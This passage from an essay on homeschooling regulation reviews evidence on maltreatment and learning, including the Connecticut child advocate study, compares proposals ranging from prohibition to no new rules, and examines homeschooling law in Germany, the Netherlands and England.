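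CRHE (2018) nevertheless attempted the comparison for deaths among children aged 6 to 17. If homeschooled children had died of abuse or neglect at the same rate as all children of that age, there would have been about 73 deaths, and the database contained 84. An expected count of 73 would commonly vary by eight or nine through chance alone, so an excess of 11 is not remarkable. If there were a fifth more homeschooled children than CRHE assumed, the expected number would have been about 88, and the excess would disappear. If the database is missing deaths, the true excess could be larger. In a later report, Homeschooling's Invisible Children (2024) acknowledges substantial uncertainty about how many children are homeschooled and how many of them are maltreated. NHERI cites a 2017 comparison by Williams that found more deaths among conventionally schooled children.

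The two sides also disagree about whom to count as homeschooled. Defenders say that a father who locks his son in a bedroom is not homeschooling him, even if he told the school he was. That is a reasonable use of the word, but excluding such cases would make homeschooling look safe by definition. A legislator deciding whether to require notice has to consider everyone who can use the exemption, including people who use it dishonestly.

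Barbara Knox and other child abuse pediatricians studied 28 tortured children from five American medical centers. Of those old enough for school, 29 percent had never been allowed to attend, and parents had withdrawn another 47 percent to homeschool them, typically after a child protection agency had closed a case on the family. NHERI objects that the cases were not representative and that the doctors did not include every case as it arrived. Even a perfect sample of tortured children would not show what share of homeschooled children are tortured, which must be tiny. But the study is good evidence that some people who torture children take them out of school to avoid discovery, and that is a reason for concern however rare they are.

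### Connecticut's records

Connecticut's Office of the Child Advocate, a state agency that reviews public services for children, investigated homeschooling after the Waterbury man's rescue. As the Office of the Child Advocate's *2024-2025 Annual Report* (2025) explains, it found 1,547 children aged 7 to 11 whose parents had withdrawn them from school over three years with the stated purpose of homeschooling. Before they left, 31 percent had been chronically absent and 19 percent had identified special educational needs. The office picked half of the 1,547 at random, 774 children, and looked for their families in the records of the Department of Children and Families (DCF), the state's child protection agency. It found that:

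- 177 children, or 22.9 percent, lived in a family with at least one accepted report, which is a report that DCF judged to merit more attention.
- 61 children, or 7.9 percent, lived in a family with four or more accepted reports.
- 75 children, or just under 10 percent, lived in a family with at least one substantiated investigation, in which DCF concluded that abuse or neglect had occurred.

The Yankee Institute, an advocacy group opposed to the proposed rules, says in *The State's War on Homeschooling Rests on Bad Data* that 3.8 percent also had a caregiver on the state's register of people with substantiated allegations against them.

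A report is an allegation, and it may come from a teacher who misread a bruise or a relative acting out of spite. Of the 177 children whose families had an accepted report, 102 lived in families where DCF had never substantiated one. Some reports may also concern another child in the family, or date from when the withdrawn child was still in school. The reports therefore don't show that nearly a quarter of the withdrawn children had been abused, or that homeschooling led to any abuse that occurred.

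Bartholet says that earlier reports of maltreatment predict later maltreatment, whether or not they were substantiated. She also cites a study by Emily Putnam-Hornstein in which an earlier allegation was the strongest independent predictor that a child would die of an injury before age five. An agency can fail to substantiate a true allegation because a frightened child says nothing. It is sensible to look more carefully at a family with many reports, even though the reports do not prove guilt.

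According to the Yankee Institute article, a homeschooling legal group asked three statisticians to examine the Connecticut study, then declared that its figures had "no statistical value". That is an overstatement, because a random sample of half the 1,547 children estimates the share for the whole group to within about two percentage points. The serious weakness is the lack of a comparison. CT Mirror reports that the state keeps no equivalent data on the families of public school pupils. Hyunil Kim and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 37 percent of American children are the subject of a child protection investigation before they turn 18, which suggests that Connecticut's 22.9 percent may be quite ordinary. But their estimate covers children nationwide up to age 18, and most of the Connecticut children were years younger than that, so it cannot show whether the Connecticut figure is unusual.

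The office did compare the homeschooled children with a smaller group who had left for private schools, whose families had lower rates. But parents who can pay private school fees tend to be richer, and poor families come to the attention of child protection agencies more often. The study also excludes children who never enrolled. Inside Investigator reported that a state commission dismissed a request for the underlying records, ruling that they were exempt from disclosure, so outsiders cannot easily improve on the study.

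### Comparisons with schoolchildren

A few researchers have directly compared abuse among homeschooled and schooled people. Ray and M. Danish Shakeel hired an independent survey company to question 1,253 adults, 231 of them formerly homeschooled, about their childhoods. After adjusting for family background, they found no difference in sexual abuse, physical abuse, emotional abuse or neglect. Ray has campaigned for homeschooling for decades, but Hamlin, who is critical of much of the field, calls this a well-performed study. He thinks adults looking back are likely to be more candid than parents or children who are still homeschooling.

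A sample of 231 could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points. It has almost no chance of including a child who was locked up for years, and it cannot include anyone who died of abuse. NHERI's *Child Abuse and Neglect of the Homeschooled Versus the Conventionally Schooled* draws the suitably modest conclusion that research provides no strong evidence of significantly more or less maltreatment in either group. A page on sexual abuse from CRHE's database project comes close to the same conclusion, saying that rates are likely similar but the risks take different forms.

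Critics also cite surveys of volunteers. Bartholet cites one of 3,700 homeschool graduates, by CRHE and an organization of former homeschoolers, in which 42 percent reported abuse or neglect. She acknowledges that the respondents selected themselves. People with painful memories had a strong reason to respond, as proud parents did to send Ray their children's scores, so neither figure describes homeschoolers in general.

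In a 2022 study that did not use surveys, Angela Dills examined what happened to children in each state after it passed a law permitting homeschooling, adjusting for lasting differences between states and for national trends. Reports of maltreatment did not change, but child homicides rose slightly. Hamlin warns that authorities may detect less abuse once families can keep children at home, so abuse could rise without a rise in reports. Homicides are much harder to conceal, so the small increase is worth investigating further, though it is weak evidence on its own.

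Ray's *Homeschool child abuse shows no relationship to degree of government regulation*, which compares states with strict and lax rules, has the same difficulty. In states with stricter rules, more adults may see homeschooled children and discover abuse that would go unnoticed elsewhere. A strict state could then prevent some abuse, detect more of the rest, and record the same rate as a state that did neither.

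### What follows from missing evidence

Reich cites the gaps in this research as a reason to register all homeschooled children and test their basic skills. Defenders of homeschooling reply that a state with no evidence of harm has no grounds to act. Each side accuses the other of an argument from ignorance, which treats a lack of proof for one claim as proof of its opposite.

Some people on both sides of the homeschooling debate wrongly argue that homeschooled children must be learning, or must be failing, because nobody has shown otherwise. A lack of evidence counts against a claim only if somebody looked where the evidence would have appeared. If a state tested every homeschooled child for ten years and found few who could not read, that would be excellent evidence that most were learning. Connecticut has never tested its homeschooled children, so its lack of evidence that they are failing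 means very little.

Reich does not commit the fallacy, since he concludes only that the state should find out. But ignorance alone is a weak reason to investigate, as Glanzer's comparison with family meals shows. The state also needs some reason to expect a serious problem. It has one for basic skills, since courts have dealt with homeschooled children who could not read, and Green-Hennessy's survey suggests a similar problem. This evidence justifies a short reading test, but hardly a yearly inspection of everything a family teaches.

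Defenders' better reply is that the state could learn much of this without giving parents new duties. Hamlin points out that some states already require homeschooled children to take state tests. Researchers could follow those results over time and compare each child's progress in years at home and years at school. That would remove many of the differences between families, but not whatever made the parents switch. Connecticut could also randomly select 774 public school pupils of the same ages and look up their families in the same DCF records. Until it does, the state is at fault for the lack of a comparison, which should not be held against homeschoolers.

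These methods would still leave out the children who most worry Reich. Parents who expect their children to be tested may teach differently from parents who know they never will be, so results from strict states cannot simply be applied to lax ones. Free voluntary tests, which Angela Watson of Johns Hopkins has suggested as an incentive, would mainly attract confident families. In a state that now checks nothing, only mandatory testing of all homeschooled children can show how many are not learning to read.

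Testing every homeschooled child would remove the bias that comes from studying only volunteers, but it would not show whether homeschooling caused the results. If 8 percent of homeschooled ten-year-olds could not read, for example, researchers still would not know whether those children would have learned to read in school, so they could not use the results to rank homeschooling against schools. The state would, however, know which children needed help.

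The argument from missing evidence is weaker for safety. A reading test would not reveal abuse, because a badly beaten child may still read well. Somebody who meets her might notice an injury that a mailed portfolio would not show. A check of child protection records, which Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes as part of a new state law, can identify adults already under suspicion but not those whom nobody has reported. Parents determined to hide a child may also ignore a duty to register. If the child once attended school, a missing form could prompt somebody to ask where she went. Officials could not notice that a child who never enrolled was missing unless they had another record of her, such as a birth certificate.

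## Which requirements can a liberal state justify?

The gaps in the research give a state a reason to test whether homeschooled children can read. Critics of homeschooling want much more than a reading test, while its defenders want less. In his reply to Glanzer, Reich warns that philosophy alone cannot settle this dispute. He thinks the principles of liberal democracy require a few policies, such as equal rights for every citizen, and rule out others, such as letting rich candidates buy votes. Most policies lie in between, and citizens may adopt or reject them democratically. A liberal state may therefore be free to impose a requirement without being obliged to.

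Some scholars think states are obliged to regulate homeschooling. McDaniel (2015), in *Child's Play*, describes an argument for this by the legal scholar Kimberly Yuracko. American courts sometimes hold private organizations to the state's own constitutional duties when they monopolize a public function, and Yuracko thinks homeschooling parents have such a monopoly over their children's education. McDaniel replies that "monopolist" is the wrong word for people who usually understand and cherish the child's interests better than anyone, and he advises supporters of regulation to rely on the state's interests instead. For the sake of argument, he assumes homeschooling is a fundamental right, so a rule restricting it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. A requirement that meets this standard should be acceptable even to many people who believe in strong parental rights.

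The main proposals range from banning homeschooling to adding no new rules. James Dwyer, whose attack on parental rights Gilles answered, wrote one with the historian Shawn Peters. Kunzman (2009) developed a milder one in *Understanding homeschooling* after six years of research among homeschooling families.

| Proposal | What parents need before they start | Checks afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Fineman and Shepherd | Parents may not homeschool | None |
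| Bartholet | Permission, which they must justify again every year | Yearly tests and at least two home visits a year |
| Dwyer and Peters | A high school diploma or equivalent, and evidence that they can teach the child | Regular review or contact with someone outside the family |
| Reich | Registration, proof that their arrangements meet educational standards, and a curriculum that includes other values | Yearly standardized tests |
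| Kunzman | Registration | A basic skills test every year or two |
| Glanzer | Nothing, unless the state first justifies a rule | Tests for children who use publicly funded classes; otherwise, action only on evidence of failure |
| HSLDA | Nothing beyond current law | Nothing beyond current law |

### Prohibition

Fineman and Shepherd base their case on vulnerability theory, which holds that everyone is exposed to injury, illness and bad luck throughout life. People differ in their resilience, meaning the resources they have for coping, such as money, knowledge and friends. People build resilience through institutions, beginning with the family and the school, so the state is responsible for making those institutions work. A poor education can limit a woman to poor jobs, which can leave her insecure in old age. Fineman and Shepherd accept that some homeschooled children receive fine educations,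 but they consider homeschooling too unreliable.

This reasoning supports a public duty to ensure that every child is educated, but officials could meet that duty by checking on children at home. Fineman and Shepherd reply that regulation would not work, because home inspections would be expensive and the public would find them too intrusive, and because rules about what parents may tell their children might violate freedom of speech. In 2012, officials in Alberta, Canada, interpreted a law on respect for diversity to mean that homeschooling parents could not teach that being gay is a sin. HSLDA accused the province of planning to interfere in private family conversations. Fineman and Shepherd conclude that if parents will not accept even basic monitoring, the state has to prohibit homeschooling.

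That conclusion doesn't follow from the Alberta dispute. A rule about what parents say about sexuality is exceptionally hard to enforce, but officials can find out whether a child can read without listening to the family's conversations. And if public hostility would defeat home inspections, it would probably defeat a ban too.

Fineman and Shepherd's economic argument resembles Lubienski's concern that public schools suffer when committed families leave. They compare leaving to pollution, which economists call an externality because the harm falls on other people. They argue that a ban on homeschooling would make dissatisfied parents work to improve the schools. Their main example is the departure of white families from city schools after *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation. But those families mostly left for suburbs and private schools, so the example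 is a better argument against those choices than against homeschooling. Fineman and Shepherd also note that taxes and subsidies can correct externalities, and homeschooling parents already pay taxes for schools their children do not attend.

Supporters of a ban on homeschooling have a good answer to the fear that it would give the state control over children's upbringing. School takes up about 1,260 of a child's 5,475 waking hours a year, or 23 percent, which leaves parents plenty of time to pass on their beliefs. But that time does little to help a child whose classmates bully him for most of the school day.

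### A presumptive ban

Bartholet would make exceptions for children like him. Parents could also ask to homeschool a gifted athlete or artist who needs a flexible schedule, a child with a disability that the school cannot accommodate, or a child they would educate significantly better than the local school does. Even then, the child would have to attend school for some classes and activities, such as civics and physical education.

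She thinks curriculum reviews and tests would not be enough without a ban. She believes many homeschooling parents are determined to protect their children from competing beliefs and could submit an acceptable curriculum without changing their minds. She also does not want officials to judge which parents' views are too extreme, because courts might find that this entangles the state in religion. She draws on the law professor Ira Lupu, who applies the separation of powers to childhood. If parents, teachers and other adults share influence over a child, none of them can easily dominate the child.

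A complete ban on homeschooling would spare officials from judging parents' beliefs, but Bartholet would allow exceptions. To get one, parents would have to show that their plan exposes the child to varied views, so officials would have to decide whether a devout mother's lessons were broad enough. Part-time school attendance is a better solution, because the child would meet other people whatever her mother taught. A state could require it without banning homeschooling.

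Bartholet admits that officials would wrongly refuse some good parents. She considers the harm limited because most children would do all right in public school, and their parents could supplement it at home. Scott Woodruff, a lawyer at HSLDA, objects in a reply to her that school superintendents would have a conflict of interest, since their districts would lose money for each pupil they allowed to leave. Bartholet proposes giving the decision to a higher authority or allowing appeals. Either would reduce the conflict of interest, but families would still have to argue their case again every year.

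### Permission with conditions

Dwyer and Peters reject a ban on homeschooling, according to Emily Wenneborg's (2019) review of their book *Homeschooling*. They argue that homeschooling is neither always good for children nor always bad, because on any view of a good education, some possible home would provide it better than a regular school and another would provide it terribly. They add that a child has a basic right to remain undisturbed in her own home. They believe the state can identify grossly neglectful parents and forbid only them to homeschool.

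Dwyer gives parents' own interests very little weight, yet he proposes a milder policy than Bartholet's. The main check would be a meeting, perhaps twice a year, at which an assessor reviewed the child's work and interviewed her. The school district would employ the assessor, ideally a former homeschooling parent, because Dwyer and Peters believe families have made a mockery of assessments by people they choose themselves. Parents could instead enroll the child in school part-time or arrange for another adult to see her regularly. If the review revealed a problem, the response would depend on how serious it was and aim to supply whatever the parents could not.

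Wenneborg objects that Dwyer and Peters assume the wisest possible officials while worrying about the worst real parents. A district may not be able to find assessors who are both knowledgeable and sympathetic. The criticism is fair. It also applies to other proposals, especially those that give officials a lot of discretion, because a biased assessor can do more harm when judging whether a home is "adequate" than when marking a spelling test.

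She also asks why a state that cannot judge religious truth should be trusted to judge a child's best interests. That is a good question when officials are judging whether a child's social life is broad enough, but they can check whether the child can read a bus timetable without relying on a theory of the good life. Wenneborg suggests relying more on local communities and networks of homeschoolers, whose advice parents are more likely to accept. But an isolated family may not belong to any such community, or may belong to one that sees nothing wrong.

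### Curriculum or assessment?

Reich's rules include controls on what parents plan to teach and tests of what the child has learned. He calls the list "tentative and provisional". Glanzer points out that Reich also hopes to draw families back to public schools.

Officials can easily collect plans and records but learn little from them. Kunzman visited a Los Angeles mother who had to keep a daily log of her daughters' schoolwork. She logged background classical music as fine arts, an episode of *Little House on the Prairie* as history, and working out what $2 would buy at a Disneyland gift shop as math. In Tennessee, a teenager told him she had already finished Latin, which "was pretty much looking up words in the dictionary". A twelve-year-old girl in Vermont needed a yearly evaluation from a teacher. The teacher, who attended the family's church, had the girl's mother write the letter for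 him to sign. Kunzman was confident the letter was accurate, but dishonest parents could easily get a false one signed the same way. The Conversation's *Who should monitor homeschooling* likewise warns that an approved plan may have little to do with what happens during the year.

Even parents who follow an approved curriculum may defeat its purpose. Glanzer argues that Reich's required materials, or a course at a community college, would hardly guarantee that a child seriously considers other ways to live. Kunzman describes an Oregon mother, Cynthia Carroll, who spent several weeks teaching her children about evolution in order to show that the theory was fatally flawed. One of her daughters told him it was good to see what some people believe, but that there was "no way" she would believe it herself. Carroll could have documented the lessons in detail for an official, but the official would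 have had to sit in on them to find out how she presented the theory.

Glanzer's objection is very damaging to a curriculum rule meant to produce reflection, but it has less force if the rule is only meant to teach children what other people think. Carroll's daughter did learn about evolution, and a test could have shown whether she understood it. A list of subjects can also help conscientious parents see what other children are learning.

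Assessment can reveal problems that do not show up in records. In the same Tennessee family, Kunzman watched a father give his nine-year-old daughter an excellent lesson in shading a drawing. Her twelve-year-old brother sat beside them, multiplying five by nine by counting to forty-five on his fingers. A log of that afternoon would list art and math. A short arithmetic test would show that the boy needed help, though it would not show how well his sister could draw.

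### Clarity and capacity

A state that requires assessment must still decide what to assess. Kunzman's two proposed tests for legal rights can guide that decision. Clarity requires broad agreement on what satisfying an interest involves, including a measurable threshold. Capacity requires that the state be able to secure the interest when parents do not.

The clarity test may seem to put children's rights to a popular vote, although rights are supposed to protect people from majorities. Kunzman replies that people work out what a right includes by reasoning with one another, and that reasonable disagreement should make a state wary of using force. Others may object that the state must provide whatever a child has a moral right to, however difficult that is. He answers that a state weakens legal rights in general when it promises ones it cannot deliver. An interest that fails the tests can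 still be a moral right. Parents ought to respect it, and other people may urge them to do so.

Literacy and numeracy pass both tests. People disagree about how much mathematics a child needs, but few deny that she needs to add and subtract. An examiner can measure basic skills fairly objectively, and if a child lacks them, the state can offer her teaching that works for most children.

Civic education is harder to classify. Kunzman spent six years following Generation Joshua, HSLDA's civic education program. Its members knew more about politics and were more active in it than almost any student he had met in ten years of teaching high school. But they rarely considered their opponents' best arguments or the possibility that reasonable people might disagree with them. They would easily pass a test of civic knowledge without having the civic virtues, such as tolerance and willingness to compromise,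 that many theorists care about most. Kunzman thinks nobody can measure those virtues in a standardized way.

Kunzman therefore leaves civics out of his proposal. He accepts that people could probably agree on a core of facts and test them, but he argues that knowing these facts is not the heart of citizenship and that testing them might distract teachers from the rest. But a basic reading test also leaves out most of what makes reading worthwhile. Kunzman notes that only 27 percent of American high school seniors reached the "proficient" level in a national civics assessment in 2006, which casts some doubt on the state's capacity to teach the subject. A civics requirement could set a much lower threshold, however. A seventeen-year-old should know that she will soon be able to vote and that her parents cannot choose her candidate, and a teacher could explain both in an afternoon. By Kunzman's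 own criteria, a state could justify a short civics test.

Autonomy fails both tests, and a custody case shows that courts are badly suited to judging it. In 2011, New Hampshire's highest court upheld an order that sent ten-year-old Amanda Kurowski to public school after her parents, who shared responsibility for her, disagreed about homeschooling. The lower court had cited a counselor's finding that she "appeared to reflect her mother's rigidity on questions of faith". Kunzman asks how many ten-year-olds have nuanced religious views, and whether the court would have worried as much about a girl with rigid views on the environment. If autonomy became a legal right, officials would have to make such judgments even when a child's parents agreed.

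Glanzer adds that immigrants can become United States citizens without showing that they are autonomous, that is, that they have reflected critically on their basic commitments. They must show that they can use English, know some history and government, and are attached to the principles of the Constitution.

Even with a reliable measure of autonomy, people would disagree about which requirements are justified. Kunzman imagines a weekly pill that turns children into fully autonomous, virtuous citizens but makes some of them allergic to their parents. Many reasonable people would refuse it, because a close family also matters to a good life. A state can fail to justify an effective requirement because of what the child would lose.

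### A basic skills test for everyone

Kunzman concludes that the state should register homeschooled children, test their basic skills, and regulate little else about their education. He opposes giving them the full state examinations that public school pupils take. These cover some material that a person can live independently without knowing. Indiana's standards, for example, expected pupils to describe Charlemagne's achievements and to know how certain structures in cells evolved.

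He doubts that testing would cost more than evaluating thousands of logs and portfolios. He also expects testing to meet less resistance. The parents he met who taught well were generally willing to accept a test, because they understood it would help children whose education was being neglected. But Carrie Shaw, an impressive homeschooling mother in Indiana, told him she would join the opposition "in a heartbeat" if officials told her what to teach and how.

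A test needs safeguards to be worth giving. Oregon required a neutral person to administer its tests, but Carroll bent the rules and tested her own children. Her neighbors had never registered, so nobody tested their children. A state would need to register children who have never attended school, have someone outside the family give the test, and choose the test rather than leave that choice to parents, as many states do.

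The low standard is a weakness. A student who can read a newspaper and calculate her change may pass every year and still reach eighteen without the algebra or science she needs for the career she wants. Kunzman accepts this limit because reasonable people disagree about higher standards, but the threshold could rise with age without becoming very controversial. For example, far more people would agree that sixteen-year-olds should understand percentages than that they should know about Charlemagne.

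### Agreed measures and no new rules

Glanzer is closer to Kunzman than his opposition to Reich suggests. He wants the state to use outcome measures that the community accepts, and he mentions the Iowa Basic Skills Test as a common measure of children's progress. He differs from Kunzman mainly on who should have to be tested, because he puts the burden of proof on the state.

Glanzer also holds that children deserve a way to leave any education that fails to teach them basic skills, whether in a public school, a private school or at home. The principle is attractive because it applies the same standard to the state as to parents. But it supports universal testing more strongly than Glanzer allows, because a child taught at home has no way to leave if nobody knows that she cannot read.

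Woodruff opposes any new rule, including a test. He argues that education is a normal family function, like feeding and dressing children, and that every rule creates another way for good parents to get into trouble. Valerie Bradley, a mother in Ohio, forgot to submit a required form but sent it promptly after the school reminded her. She was still convicted of a crime, and HSLDA's lawyers took almost two years to get the conviction reversed. In New York City, Tanya Acevedo filed her papers on time, but the official who received them did not tell a colleague. The school counted her child absent and reported her to child protective services, which investigated her for neglect.

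HSLDA selected these cases, so we cannot tell from them how often such mistakes happen, but they show that even a simple duty to register can cause serious harm when officials enforce it badly. A state could prevent much of this harm by sending reminders and not treating a late form as a crime or evidence of neglect.

Woodruff also compares New York, which requires detailed plans, attendance records, four progress reports a year and a year-end assessment, with New Jersey, which requires no paperwork. He says that children in the most regulated states do no better than those in the least regulated, and concludes that the extra rules are useless. He cites no source for this, and most research on homeschooled children's scores relies on volunteers. Even if he is right, the comparison mainly gives us reason to doubt the value of paperwork. Kunzman's proposal would let New York abolish most of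 its requirements.

Finally, Woodruff argues that parents who fail to educate their children already face punishment, and that new rules for everyone would punish the innocent. An hour-long reading test every year or two is an inconvenience, and calling it a punishment is an exaggeration. His complaint is more serious if a family can lose its permission to homeschool because of a check.

### When a check flags the wrong families

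An invented example shows how often that could happen. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 homeschooling families pose a serious risk to their children. The state checks all 1,000 against child protection records and other information, and flags those that look dangerous. The check flags 80 percent of the families that pose a serious risk and 15 percent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
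| Serious risk | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No serious risk | 147 | 833 | 980 |
| Total | 163 | 837 | 1,000 |

The check flags 163 families, but only 16 of them, about one in ten, pose a serious risk. It misses another 4 that do. The check classifies most families of both kinds correctly, but most of its flags are wrong because families that pose no serious risk outnumber the others 49 to 1. Flagging 15 percent of them produces 147 false flags, compared with the 16 correct flags from catching 80 percent of the families that pose a serious risk.

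If a flag blocks homeschooling, the state stops 163 families, 147 of them wrongly, or about nine for every one it stops rightly. The four families the flag missed can keep homeschooling, and their neighbors may worry less because the authorities have approved them. Bartholet's proposal comes close to a block. She would apply a strong presumption against homeschooling by parents who have a troubling record with child protection services, though they could try to overcome it.

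If a flag only prompts a visit, the same mistakes do much less damage. Suppose a visitor recognizes 14 of the 16 dangerous families and wrongly judges 7 of the other 147 to be dangerous. The state would then act against 21 families, two-thirds of which would pose a serious risk. The visitor would also clear two dangerous families, bringing the number missed to six. The state would make 163 visits, compared with 2,000 a year if officials visited all 1,000 families twice.

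Dwyer and Peters are confident that the state can identify grossly neglectful parents, which is much more plausible if officials look into each case before forbidding homeschooling. A visit still has drawbacks, as Acevedo's experience shows, so the kind of visit should match the reason for it. A family whose son has failed a reading test needs a visit from a reading teacher, while a report of violence calls for a child protection worker. Blocking homeschooling immediately makes more sense when the evidence is much stronger than a flag, such as a court finding that a father severely injured his child.

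A failed reading test reveals a problem directly, unlike a flag based on family records, which predicts one. A ten-year-old who fails twice under fair conditions very probably reads badly, but the result does not show whether school would help her. Kunzman recommends that repeated failure lead to a closer look at the home, the teaching and the child's needs. He argues that if failure automatically ended homeschooling, the state should also close every public school whose pupils fail.

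Seven-year-old Veronica Rivera, a daughter in the Los Angeles family he visited, struggled to read, largely because of earlier hearing problems. During one lesson, her mother repeatedly corrected and mocked her pronunciation of "word" until she cried. A test would show that Veronica was behind. A visitor who watched that lesson could also consider whether she needed a speech therapist, whether her mother needed help with teaching, or whether she would learn better at school.

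## What do governments require, and what reasons do they give?

Germany, the Netherlands, England, Connecticut and New Hampshire have all chosen rules other than the register and basic skills test that Kunzman recommends. Germany forbids nearly all homeschooling, while New Hampshire dropped most of its requirements in July 2026. Officials, legislators and judges defend these laws for different reasons, and a rule that protects children from violence may do nothing to help them learn to read.

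### Germany

Each German state has its own school law. In Baden-Württemberg, officials may permit other teaching in place of primary school only in exceptional circumstances, and in Hesse only for compelling reasons. Parents may choose a private school, including a religious one, but the state approves only schools whose aims, facilities and teacher training match those of its own schools. Homeschooling has been illegal in Germany since 1919, according to DW's *European court rules against German homeschooling family* (2019).

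Fritz and Marianna Konrad, members of a Christian community strongly attached to the Bible, challenged the ban. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Konrad v. Germany* (2006), they objected to sex education, growing violence among pupils, and the witches and dwarfs in fairy tales read in class. They taught their two children using a syllabus from the Philadelphia School, which helps devout parents teach at home and trains staff to supervise them. The state does not recognize the school. The local education office refused to exempt the children from primary school, and every German court that considered the case sided with the office.

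The German courts defended compulsory attendance for its social purpose, and did not argue that the children were learning too little. The appeals court in Baden-Württemberg held that attendance was meant to bring together children from all backgrounds, so it did not matter whether home teaching was as effective as primary school. The Federal Constitutional Court added that regular contact with others teaches children to live with people who disagree with them and to hold a minority opinion themselves. It also wanted to prevent "parallel societies" of people who live apart because of their convictions, and thought that minorities should not exclude themselves any more than society should exclude them.

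The Konrads then went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. They relied on a clause of the European Convention on Human Rights that obliges states to respect parents' religious and philosophical convictions in education. The Court rejected their complaint as manifestly ill-founded, for these reasons:

1. The clause follows a sentence that guarantees the child's right to education, so parents' convictions deserve respect only where they do not conflict with that right.
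2. States have to regulate education, and European countries disagree about whether children must attend school. Each country therefore has some freedom to decide for itself, which the Court calls a margin of appreciation.
3. The German courts reasonably believed that home teaching could not integrate children into society as well as school does.
4. The Konrads could still teach their children about their faith after school and at weekends, so the burden on them was not disproportionate.

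The ruling allows states to ban homeschooling but does not recommend it. The Court asked whether Germany's view was one a European state may take, and the same reasoning would let England permit homeschooling. The Court also did not examine whether homeschooled people grow up less tolerant or less involved in society. But the Konrads had said they did not want their children to have regular contact with other children, so the argument about isolation applied more to them than to most homeschooling families.

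Dirk and Petra Wunderlich, from Hesse in Germany, refused to send their four children to school and kept refusing after they paid the fines. In 2012 a family court transferred their right to decide where the children lived to the youth office, the local child welfare agency. Officials tried several times to assess what the children knew, but the family would not cooperate. In August 2013 police officers helped carry the children out of the house one by one. The children spent three weeks in a children's home and returned to their parents once the parents had agreed to send them to school.

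In *Wunderlich v. Germany* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Germany had not violated the parents' right to respect for family life by removing their children from the home. It accepted that preventing social isolation was a relevant reason for the removal. It also gave weight to what officials knew at the time: Mr. Wunderlich had called children the "property" of their parents, officials could not rule out a risk of physical harm, and the family had blocked the assessment that might have reassured them. The court considered, too, that fines had not worked and that the separation was short.

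The European Centre for Law and Justice had argued before the Court that the Convention should protect homeschooling. Foltzenlogel (2019), writing for the center in *Wunderlich v. Germany*, objects that the Court endorsed removing children as a sanction. The objection has some merit, since the Court treated enforcing school attendance as a relevant reason for separating a family. But it does not follow that German officials may remove any homeschooled child. A family that let an assessor in and had children in a sports club would have a much stronger case against removal.

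Germany's ban on homeschooling is settled law, but the state has no good way to enforce it against parents who will accept any punishment short of losing their children. In this case, the assessment found nothing alarming about the children's knowledge. They attended school for a year, and then their parents withdrew them again. In August 2014 an appeals court in Frankfurt gave the parents back the right to decide where the children lived. The judges reasoned that only permanent removal would have kept the children in school, and that it would have affected them more than homeschooling did. They insisted that they were not permitting the parents to homeschool, which could still lead to six months in prison.

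Some families leave Germany because of its ban on homeschooling. Uwe and Hannelore Romeike moved to Tennessee in 2008 after police had taken their children to school and officials had imposed fines worth more than $15,000, according to Dixie Dillon Lane's history of American homeschooling, *Skipping School* (2026). An immigration judge granted them asylum in 2010, but higher authorities reversed the decision, reasoning that Germany had prosecuted the Romeikes under a valid law, which is not persecution. The US government has let them stay under temporary arrangements, which it suddenly withdrew in 2023 and then restored. Michael Farris of HSLDA warned that if the government thinks Germany's ban respects religious freedom, it must think that an American ban would too. That does not quite follow, because a court can find that a foreign law falls short of persecution without finding that the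 US Constitution would allow the same law.

### The Netherlands

The Dutch government pays for schools of many religions and philosophies but allows homeschooling only by exemption. *Restricted Liberty, Parental Choice and Homeschooling* (Merry and Karsten, 2010) explains that the Dutch constitution guarantees freedom of education and equal funding for public and private schools. About 70 percent of parents send their children to schools founded by private associations and managed by private boards, but fully funded and regulated by the government.

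Since 1969, Dutch parents have been able to seek an exemption from compulsory schooling if the outlook of the available schools conflicts with their convictions. They may qualify, for example, if no nearby school shares their faith. An objection to teaching methods is not enough, so parents may not qualify just because they think they could teach arithmetic better than the school does. In 2006–07, parents homeschooled fewer than 250 children, about 0.01 percent of the school-age population, and these families had great difficulty arranging it.

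A former Dutch education minister, Maria van der Hoeven, said that homeschooling was not in the child's interest, and the government of the time wanted it to remain an exception. Merry and Karsten trace the resistance partly to the school system. The country has so many kinds of school that few people see why anyone would need to opt out. It also has a history of religious division, and politicians who once defended the right to be different had begun to worry about fragmentation and talk about shared values.

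Merry and Karsten call the first argument thin, because many parents homeschool for reasons that a wider choice of religious schools would not address. For example, a child may be unhappy in a large class whether the school is Catholic, Protestant or secular. They also point out that Dutch freedom of education mainly protects the people who run schools, because a school board's right to maintain the school's character counts for more than a parent's wishes.

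Merry and Karsten then consider whether homeschooling makes society less equal. Homeschooling parents tend to be motivated and well educated and to have time to teach, so their children may gain an advantage. Merry and Karsten reply that similar parents give their children the same advantages outside school hours, and those children also have the school's laboratories, teachers and clubs. On social conflict, they say nobody has convincingly shown that attending school together makes a society more cohesive. They accept that the state may protect a child's well-being and future freedom, but they think it has to consider each child separately because children's needs differ. They consider it unjust to restrict parents' choice among reasonable kinds of education unless there is clear evidence of harm.

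That conclusion is too strong for the Netherlands as Merry and Karsten describe it. In 2010 nobody oversaw homeschooled children, and little was known about whether or how their parents were teaching them, so clear evidence of harm was unlikely to turn up. Merry and Karsten recognize this problem and say that judging cases on evidence requires some oversight. They suggest periodic home inspections, which would be cheap because so few Dutch families homeschool, and they report that these families are not averse to oversight. The government was considering inspections when they wrote.

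The Dutch rule is also an odd way to protect either children or social cohesion. It refuses homeschooling to parents whose objections are practical and allows it for those whose convictions differ most from what any school teaches. The state then did not check on the families it allowed to homeschool. A law meant to protect children would have officials check how a child is doing, whatever her parents believe.

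### England

English parents must give their children a suitable full-time education, at school "or otherwise". Most parents who educate their children outside school do not have to tell anyone. The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, will change that by requiring every local authority to keep a register of children not in school.

Parents will have to supply the child's name, date of birth and address, and estimate how much time she spends learning from them and from other people. According to *Children Not in School* (2026), the Department for Education's assessment of the law's likely effects, the authority may conclude from a refusal that the child does not appear to be receiving a suitable education and demand evidence that she is. If the parents do not provide it, the authority will usually have to order them to send her to school. Parents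 who disobey risk a fine of up to £2,500, up from £1,000 before the Act.

Most parents will still be able to take a child out of school without permission. Under the Act, parents will need the local authority's consent if:

- the authority placed the child in a special school, or in an independent school for children with special educational needs;
- the authority is investigating whether the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm; or
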